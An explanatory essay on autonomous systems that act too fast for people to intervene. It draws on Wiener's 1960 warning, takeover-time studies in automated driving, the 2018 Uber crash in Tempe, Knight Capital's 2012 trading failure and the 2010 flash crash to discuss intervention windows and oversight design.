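# When Autonomous Systems Act Too Fast for Human Intervention: Which Harms Can Be Reversed and How to Keep the Ability to Intervene

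## What it means for a machine to act too fast for people to intervene

Autonomous systems are machines and computer programs that, once started, choose and carry out steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. Some trade shares, delete messages or block intruders on a computer network. Armed forces use others to select and attack targets. Many can finish an action before anyone notices it. How bad a mistaken action is depends on whether people could have stopped it and whether they can still repair it.

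In May 1960, before most of the technology existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that machines could act too fast for people to intervene. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the common belief that, because people make machines, they can change what a machine is doing whenever they like. Wiener conceded that people can probably come to understand any machine they build eventually. But over a limited range of tasks a machine works far faster than a person, so its owner may work out what it was doing only after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. Human slowness alone can then mean that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". Wiener gave the example of a driver who sees danger and reacts, but too late to avoid hitting a wall.

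Wiener said explicitly that the problem arises even when machines in no way exceed human intelligence. He concluded that if an action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to interfere before it is complete, safety depends on the purpose they put into the machine at the start, and they had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers better than he could, replied to Wiener in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (reprinted in Today in Science History), that it has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", while noting that computers had become a million times faster than the brain.

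Even if Samuel is right about will, Wiener's argument about speed still holds, because a program with no will of its own can carry out a mistaken instruction before its author spots the mistake. Samuel gave some evidence for this himself when he told the journalist Gilbert Burck that the checkers program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He also expected people's control over machines to grow with their understanding of them, according to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). Wiener would have agreed, and asked whether people would gain that understanding in time.

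### Speed and irrevocability

Wiener's phrase joins two conditions, and each is much less dangerous alone.

Whether people have time to stop an action is a separate question from whether they can undo it. A fraudulent bank transfer can go through before anyone has time to question it, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that banks catch some frauds afterwards and reverse the transaction, which returns the customer's money. A crew that demolishes the wrong house over three days does something nobody can undo, but for most of the first morning a neighbour could still run out and save much of the building. If a mistyped address flattened the house within a second, nobody could stop the demolition or undo it.

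Actions that are fast but reversible, or slow but irreversible, can still do harm. The bank can reverse a transfer only if somebody notices the fraud in time, and the slowness of the demolition helps only if a neighbour is home. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree, since a person can often repair part of a harm or pay for it. Still, considering speed and irreversibility together explains why some very fast machines trouble nobody, and why haste is worse when a choice is final. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), points out that people will usually know more later, so a quick irreversible decision, such as releasing a piece of information, gives up the chance to decide with better knowledge.

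### What counts as autonomous, and what counts as fast

"Autonomous" has several official meanings. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), refers to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that analyse data and make decisions with minimal human involvement. The Pentagon's directive on weapons uses a stricter definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It covers any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that operators can override also count, as long as they need no further action from them to attack.

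A system may also be able to act without human approval but not be allowed to. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while the directive was under review, describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can fly a whole mission by itself with an operator supervising. Anduril's chief executive says that in the field an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Whether the drone is autonomous depends on how its users choose to run it, so it is useful to ask what any system is allowed to do without human approval.

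Speed is similarly relative. A system acts at machine speed when it completes consequential steps before a person could respond to them, however long those steps take. A process that takes an hour is too fast if the only person who could judge it needs a day. Sandberg is concerned with operations that are fast relative to the human ability to control them.

People fall behind machines in at least three different ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

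- **A single fast action.** An airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. No driver could approve that decision or cancel it. Dedicated electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, as Sandberg notes, so it takes no advanced computing at all.
- **Many actions at once.** Online platforms use software to decide, at very large scale, which posts to take down. A human moderator could judge any one of those posts. Nobody could judge all of them as they come in, and it is the volume that defeats the moderator.
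- **A long unattended sequence.** A washing machine fills, heats, washes and spins over an hour or more. Anyone standing beside it could save a wool jumper from the hot cycle, but the owner has gone out, which was the point of having the machine.

The washing machine differs from the other examples because none of its steps is quick. The owner's absence prevents intervention, as speed does with the airbag. AI agents (AI models that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools) can combine all three patterns: each step may take moments, many agents may run at once, and a single job may continue for hours with nobody watching.

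### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to at least 1965, when a review for NASA divided control systems into those with and without a human in the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on robotic weapons by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, set out the now-familiar military version. In general terms, a system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts. A system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it, and one with a human out of the loop acts without any human input.

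A system with a human in the loop waits for approval, so a slow response delays the action, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts unless the supervisor stops it in time. Machine speed therefore matters mainly for on-the-loop systems. A supervisor who cannot respond before the action is over cannot use the override in practice. Human Rights Watch accordingly classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, where supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

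Speed is also the usual reason for moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to make that move to decide "at the speed of relevance", while keeping people for the ethically important decisions. This argument is strong when an opponent's pace sets the deadline. But it puts people who are considered too slow into the only arrangement that depends on their acting quickly.

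DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the loop vocabulary altogether. He objects that people can draw the loop wherever they like. For example, adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed and its distance from other traffic. A driver who steers and switches the system on and off is in the loop if the loop covers driving the car, but only on the loop if it covers just keeping the distance. He also objects that the terms set no standard for how good the human involvement must be, leave out decisions that people made earlier, and describe complicated human-machine systems badly.

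Usage outside the military adds to the confusion over the term "human on the loop". According to Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines use it for involvement in designing a system as well as monitoring it, which is much broader than being ready to override the system.

These are good reasons not to treat "there is a human in the loop" as a safety claim, but weaker reasons to abandon the terms, because most of the ambiguity goes away once the speaker names the action. We can say whether a particular transfer, deletion or launch waits for a person's approval or goes ahead unless someone objects, even when "is there a human in the loop?" has no clear answer. That doesn't establish whether the person has enough time and information to exercise judgment. If someone approves each action by routine, the system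 does wait for a person, but the approval adds little protection.

### Before, during and after

People can correct a machine on three occasions. Manheim and Homewood, adapting earlier work on autonomous weapons, label them *ex-ante*, *in-flight* and *ex-post*.

Before a system acts, designers can restrict what it can do. A car's fuel injection runs too quickly for human oversight, so engineers define strict limits and have the program enforce them. This works because fuel injection is a narrow, well-understood task. When a system's surroundings change or its scope is wide, designers cannot specify in advance every limit that will matter.

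Real-time intervention means that a person changes or stops an action while it is under way. It fails when the harm arrives before the person can understand what is happening and react. After the action, people can try to reverse the effects or make up for them, as a bank does with a fraudulent transfer. That fails if nobody detects the error, or if nothing can put it right.

The line between intervening during a process and intervening after it is partly a matter of choice. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can treat the inspector as part of the production system, and so as a human in the loop, or as a separate check on what the line has already made. Either description works for an organisation chart. But for preventing harm from defective goods, the boundary that matters is whether the product has left the building,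 because the inspector can still prevent the harm until then.

Wiener describes a machine that people can correct on only one of these three occasions. It acts too fast for them to correct it during the action, and they can't correct it afterwards because the action is irrevocable. The outcome therefore depends on the purpose and limits they gave the machine before they switched it on.

Oversight has to mean more than having a person present. The EDPS defines human oversight as monitoring a system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. A person can easily do the first two without being able to do the third. Someone watching a dashboard of completed transactions, for example, may monitor and evaluate them well but cannot stop them. Manheim and Homewood argue that all preventive oversight depends on control, because an alarm that flags odd behaviour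 prevents nothing until someone uses a control that works.

Liability, audits and accident reports hold a company accountable. They give it reasons to be careful and can keep a failure from happening twice, but they do not change the action that caused the harm. Accountability and intervention can still be close, as in EU law on online platforms, where software may take down a post alone and qualified staff get involved only afterwards, when the user complains. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether human involvement in automated decisions amounts to accountability or is largely symbolic, with "little corrective power". For a takedown, the answer probably depends on how much a late correction helps. Restoring a holiday photograph a week later fixes nearly everything, while restoring a notice about a meeting that took place yesterday fixes very little.

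### Sandberg's two gaps

Wiener wrote that man and machine "operate on two distinct time scales" and do not mesh easily. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides this mismatch into two parts.

The cybernetic gap is the difference in speed between computation and control. It arises when a process moves faster than whoever is steering it can follow. A helmsman who reacts late, for example, corrects for where the boat was a moment ago, so he turns too far, then too far back, and the boat sways from side to side. Checking the process too rarely has the same effect as reacting late, because either way the controller works from old data. Control can fail quite suddenly if the process speeds up and the controller does not, but nothing changes if both speed up together.

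The ethical gap is the difference between the speed of computation and the speed at which people set goals and deliberate about them. A drone pilot may see everything on the screen in time and still need longer to decide whether an attack is right. Sandberg observes that faster equipment makes the pilot the slowest part of the system, who can then be blamed for poor performance as well as for any wrong decision, even though responsible judgment takes time.

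The distinction matters because engineers can narrow one gap without doing much for the other. A faster automatic controller can keep up with a fast process, which may close the cybernetic gap completely. But people still have to decide what the controller should look for and protect, and they think no faster than before. Automating the intervention therefore raises Wiener's problem of purpose again, this time for the controller.

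Slowing everything down is not a general solution. Sandberg cites the Japanese warning system that stops trains before an earthquake's waves reach them, where waiting for a person's approval would defeat the purpose. He also argues that staying in a dangerous situation can be worse than taking a risk to get out of it. Judging whether a given system is too fast requires asking when people lose the chance to intervene, which harms they can undo after that, how soon someone must notice those harms, and what designers can build in beforehand to preserve the chance to intervene.

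## How much time a person needs, and how the chance to intervene is lost

To stop an action that is going wrong, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then bring the system to a halt. The time available for all of this is the intervention window. It opens at the first available sign of trouble and closes at the point of no return, the moment after which stopping the system no longer prevents the harm. Intervention works only if:

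> time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < intervention window

The sum is a simplification. The steps can overlap, as when a driver moves a foot towards the brake while still working out what is in the road, and each step takes longer for some people and on some days. A real system therefore meets the condition only with some probability. Still, time saved at any step counts equally, so an alarm that sounds three seconds sooner helps as much as a brake that acts three seconds faster. Machine speed shortens the window, and one slow step can use up all of it, however quick the others are.

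### Too many actions to review

Suppose that software proposes 60 refunds an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes to judge each one. The reviewer gets through 30 an hour, so another 30 pile up every hour, and after eight hours 240 are waiting. A refund that joins the queue at that point will wait eight more hours before anyone looks at it. Each refund is easy to judge and nothing about it is fast, yet the backlog grows without limit. To prevent that, an organisation needs:

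> actions arriving per hour < actions one reviewer can judge per hour × number of reviewers

Narrowly meeting this condition still leaves long delays. If 27 refunds an hour arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around an average of two minutes, the simplest queueing model gives an average of 20 minutes from arrival to decision. The review takes two of those minutes, and the other 18 count towards the time to notice, so too much volume also causes a failure of timing.

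When a human in the loop must approve each refund, a backlog makes customers wait, but if the human is only on the loop, refunds go out even if nobody has looked at them. Reviewers can clear the queue by giving each item less thought, as people may do when an AI agent asks for their approval all day.

Emergencies can produce the same overload within minutes. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a failure in an industrial plant may require more separate actions than an operator can carry out in the time available. She wrote that machines then have to perform some of these actions and a highly practised operator the rest.

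### Why people fail to stop a machine in time

Wiener used a distinction from neurology to explain how people lose control of a machine. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because they receive no signals about their body's position. Wiener thought ataxia could be just as disabling as paralysis. For a person in charge of a machine, paralysis means having no way to stop it, and ataxia means lacking the information needed to recognise that it should be stopped.

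Wiener's two illustrations show different failures. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and the broom has nearly drowned him by the time the master returns. Wiener tells the story straight after his remarks on ataxia, but the apprentice knows what is going wrong. He can see the water rising, knows where it is coming from and wants it to stop, but he doesn't have the charm that would stop it. Wiener adds that if the boy had had to look for the charm in his master's books of magic, he might have drowned before he found it. So a way to stop the broom may well exist, but like an emergency switch behind a locked door, it takes too long to reach.

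The other illustration is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills its owner's warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. No single bottle did any harm, and the damage built up slowly enough that the owner could have shut the factory on any working day. If the first sign of trouble was a bad month in the order book, the intervention window may have been months long, but the owner took even longer to notice the problem. A quicker off switch would not have helped, but a monthly count of unsold stock might have saved the business. The trading firm Knight Capital lacked the same kind of information in 2012 and had only minutes to find it.

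The factory shows that people can miss the chance to intervene even when nothing happens fast. Wiener extended his point about time scales to any two controllers that work together, whichever is faster.

Unlike the apprentice and the factory owner in Wiener's examples, employees often need permission to act. A technician on the night shift may see a fault, understand it and be able to reach the switch, but still need a manager's approval to use it. Calling the manager adds a few minutes to the time to decide, and if nobody answers, the technician is as powerless as the apprentice. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false in 1983. Petrov had 30 minutes and the power to override the system, and the essay raises the question of whether someone in that position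 today would have the same power. The essay doesn't answer this, but the operators of any particular system can, by checking who may stop it without consulting anyone.

### How long the steps take

Some of the most extensive measurements of human intervention come from cars that drive themselves part of the time and then hand control back. In an experiment with one of the faster results, drivers took 0.87 seconds on average to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign. This was close to a simple reaction because there was one signal and one correct response.

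*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which cites the experiment, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time here means the time from a warning or a hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The 520 average times, from different groups and conditions, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

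The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in situations that Zhang and colleagues classed as highly urgent, and 3.95 seconds where urgency was low. When an experiment compared a long deadline with a short one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer under the long one. These times therefore depend on how fast drivers choose to respond as well as how fast they can, and a designer who gives people five more seconds should expect them to use some of that time.

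The figures also hide the slowest people, because each of the 520 is an average over a group. Individuals varied more than the range suggests. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make this point about their own meta-analysis and add that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A car that allows exactly the average time would give many drivers too little. Nearly all of the studies used simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report quicker averages from records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer.

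A driver who has touched the brake still needs time to avoid the hazard. Liang and colleagues use the term "takeover buffer" for the time left after the driver has consciously resumed control. A negative buffer means the driver needed longer than the car allowed. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) then tested how large the buffer should be. In a simulator, 57 people did a memory task while their car travelled at 100 km/h. Three beeps signalled them to take over when they were seven seconds away from a crash blocking the lane. Safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about five to six seconds. Adding the 2.72-second average gives a total of roughly eight seconds, although the two numbers come from different experiments and drivers.

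The simulator study also suggests that complexity makes it harder to intervene in time. Everyone had seven seconds, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt that they had less time. They had to see the obstacle and also decide whether there was room to change lanes.

On real roads, danger often keeps growing after the driver has stepped in. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers from 364 drivers, whose cars could steer and control speed under supervision. In 2,031 of them, the car was still gaining on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles held their speeds) fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds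 before. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter had not resolved within five seconds.

Part of the delay is physical, because brakes need time to work and the vehicle in front may also be slowing. Wang and Zhou therefore warn against interpreting the delay as human reaction time. But it still counts towards the time needed to stop, and a safety case that covers only the time until the driver's foot reaches the pedal omits it.

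Driving is also a fairly easy case, because a driver who looks up can usually see what is wrong, whereas someone taking over a chemical plant cannot. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has minimal information. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable if the process could safely be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening.

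### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

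| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve onto a straight, lit stretch of road |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
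| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, which happened at 39 mph.

These numbers fit the timing condition well. The window was 5.6 seconds from the first detection. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph under full braking, which left 3.5 seconds to notice, understand and decide. A human driver would have had less time, because people coming round a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver had 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight to apply the brakes.

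The average driver in an urgent takeover study took 2.25 seconds and would have missed that deadline, but the deadline is cautious. A car braking that hard from 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, and 2.1 seconds before impact the car in the crash was still about 135 feet away, so a somewhat slower driver could have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

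The actual operator was looking down for about 4.6 of the 5.6 seconds, so when she looked up, she had only about one second left to intervene.

The software lost almost as much time. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and had to predict her path afresh. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software took 4.4 seconds to establish that she was in the way. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. Uber was counting on the operator to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's braking limit, and the software was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact.

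### Why standing by makes people worse at stepping in

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. Records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Supervising an automated system also makes lapses of attention likely, for reasons psychologists had described decades earlier.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She inferred that people cannot watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself stops working, which is another rare fault. Plant managers traditionally tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can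 write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The Tempe crash came about 39 minutes into the drive on public roads, but the operator's attention had lapsed long before then, so that figure doesn't measure how long she stayed attentive. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On her first loop of the route, 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully once they come to rely on it. Research it cites found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they tend to watch a more reliable machine less closely. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

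Nobody can say how much those uneventful trips explain what she did, but Uber had made the lapse more likely. Five months earlier it had removed the second operator from its test cars, and its supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage that would have shown her using the phone.

Supervisors can lose skill as well as attention. An experienced operator adjusts an industrial process with few movements, and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who has spent months only monitoring may have become a novice again. The automation is also likely to hand over control when something unusual has happened, so the operator faces the hardest problems while out of practice. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who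 had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

The Tempe crash provides no evidence that the operator had lost the skill to take control, and she could do so when alerted. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car warned her that its automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, which is close to the average in the takeover studies.

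Automation can also shorten the time a person has to intervene. Bainbridge observed that a controller which keeps correcting for a developing fault hides it, because the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate. The first sign then comes late, and even an attentive person has little time left to act. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also doubted that a person could check a fast computer's decisions as it made them, since its owners had presumably installed it because it took in more information and decided faster than the operator. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

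### How much training, alerts and machine backup help

Engineers can reasonably reply that these are design faults and that designs can improve, and the takeover experiments partly support this. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner on average when they could hear or feel the alert than when they could only see it, though no more than five studies made each comparison. Practice also helped, with drivers responding a full second faster the second time they had to take over. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer, so taking the device away saves about as much time as a better alert.

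These reductions are large relative to the 2.72-second average, and any one of them could have mattered in Tempe. An audible alert at first detection would have given the operator 5.6 seconds. If the operator had again responded within three seconds, the car could have stopped. But the software had not yet identified the object as a person in the car's path, and an alert for every uncertain object would have gone off constantly. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may think a very early request is a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it.

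Saving a second or so is also useful only when the window is a few seconds long. The bottle factory's owner would not have noticed the difference, and no training will fit a human decision into a few milliseconds. The experiments do not show how long the benefit of practice lasts, since drivers had usually rehearsed shortly before. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control or simulator sessions to maintain operators' skills, but warned that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

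Shared control, in which the machine keeps part of the job, helps more when there is very little time to intervene. For instance, the machine can brake when the driver has not. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with such a system, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. For the NTSB investigation, Volvo simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the driver did nothing. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

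Those results come from a manufacturer testing its own product, and they assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady pace. An independent British research centre supported them with a test-track reconstruction, in which a standard Volvo either missed a moving dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. In the simulation, the driver was warned 2.5 seconds before impact, which is barely longer than drivers take, on average, to take over when the need is urgent. The brakes came on automatically 1.4 seconds before impact.

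By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It had also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said the second operator and the camera began to address the problem of oversight, but it had no measurements of how much more attentive the operators had become.

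Wang and Zhou argue that a car should keep assessing the danger after the driver takes over, because the driver may brake too weakly at first. The car can then compensate until the driver catches up. Bainbridge had set a stricter rule for failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, as they can in a nuclear reactor. These need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

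## Trading: losing control in minutes and in milliseconds

Financial markets are a good place to test Bainbridge's rule that a failure too fast for people needs a reliable automatic response. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of US share volume in 2019. Exchanges timestamp each order, often to the millisecond, so investigators can work out how long anyone had to step in. People have lost control of trading in episodes lasting 45 minutes, about five minutes, and a fraction of a second.

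### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, an American broker, turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

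The error was in Knight's router, the program that sent orders to exchanges. When a customer's order arrived, the router split it into smaller orders and kept sending them until it had bought or sold the full amount, so it had to count the shares already traded. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved Power Peg's counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. After the move, if anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

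In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

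From about 8:01 that morning, as the router handled a separate batch of early orders, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the bad trades. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not review them. To understand the error, they would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, and the firm had stopped using it nine years earlier.

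When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders and did not stop. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made its 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which is about 1,500 trades a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Unless an exchange cancels such trades, a firm has to sell the unwanted shares and buy back the ones it sold without owning, at whatever prices it can get. Knight lost over $460 million.

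The trades accumulated in an internal account to which Knight had assigned a position limit of $2 million. Shares owned and shares owed both count towards a gross limit like this one, so the relevant total is $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If the positions grew at a constant rate throughout the 2,700 seconds:

> $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million per second
>
> $2 million ÷ $2.46 million per second ≈ 0.8 seconds

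The constant rate is an assumption, because the SEC gives no second-by-second record. The positions may well have grown more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about eight seconds. An automatic control could have stopped the router at that point. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit their profit-and-loss limits, but it had not connected this account's limit to anything that could block an order.

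Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff quickly noticed the positions building up when the market opened, but they took much longer to understand what was happening, partly because of their monitoring tool, PMON. It showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no alarms, and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports that day inaccurate. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could see that something was badly wrong but could not quickly tell where it was coming from.

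The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting is a natural response when trouble starts just after an update, because the previous version is usually safe. At Knight the previous version contained the fault, so the flagged orders now activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

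Knight's staff did not have time to diagnose the fault, but they had time to disconnect the router, which did not require knowing about the flag, the counter or the missed server. If they had done so five minutes after the market opened, the positions would have reached about $740 million, a ninth of the final total, assuming they grew at a constant rate. The loss would have been around $50 million if it grew in proportion. The loss estimate is rougher because Knight's own trades were moving prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

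Disconnecting Knight's router would also have delayed ordinary customers' orders, and the router handled at least one percent of all trading in US-listed shares. Staff who expected to find the bug within a minute or two might reasonably have kept waiting. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to such an incident, and concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to take a malfunctioning system off the market.

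A smaller accident ten months earlier could have prompted Knight to write that guidance. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when trading resumed on Monday. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, an SEC official said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. Asking this about the router would have helped Knight more than trying to predict that a technician would miss a server.

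### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's failure began inside one firm, which could have ended it by disconnecting one program, but nobody could have stopped the flash crash two years earlier that way. The Dow Jones index of leading US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, with no news to explain the swing.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, released the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its narrative at length and adds an analysis of who was trading. The two accounts are not independent, because the staff drew on an early version of that analysis.

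Both accounts centre on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole US stock market, or to protect themselves against a fall in it.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund manager's program begins to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| About 2:41 | Prices start to fall steeply |
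| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading restarts, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back almost to its level before the fall |

The seller was a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that placed an order worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it already held. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. Heavy volume can mean that many buyers have arrived, but it can also mean that traders are hurriedly passing the same contracts to one another, in which case a rule like this speeds up the selling at a bad moment. By 2:45 the program had sold about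 35,000 contracts.

At first, other traders absorbed the selling. They included long-term investors and high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells rapidly and holds few positions for long. Arbitrageurs also bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

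Kirilenko and colleagues compared high-frequency traders' holdings with prices, second by second, on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that these traders bought and sold in much the same relation to price movements on all four days, even as prices fell in the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The smaller and slower market makers, who also buy from sellers and sell to buyers within the day, did change their behaviour. Their holdings never exceeded 1,500 contracts. The two groups together had far too little capacity to absorb an order of 75,000 contracts.

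Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell considerably further. These traders normally sold contracts soon after buying them. A person supervising one of their programs would probably have seen it behaving much as it had all week and found no fault to correct. The danger came from many programs operating normally in a market that was running out of buyers.

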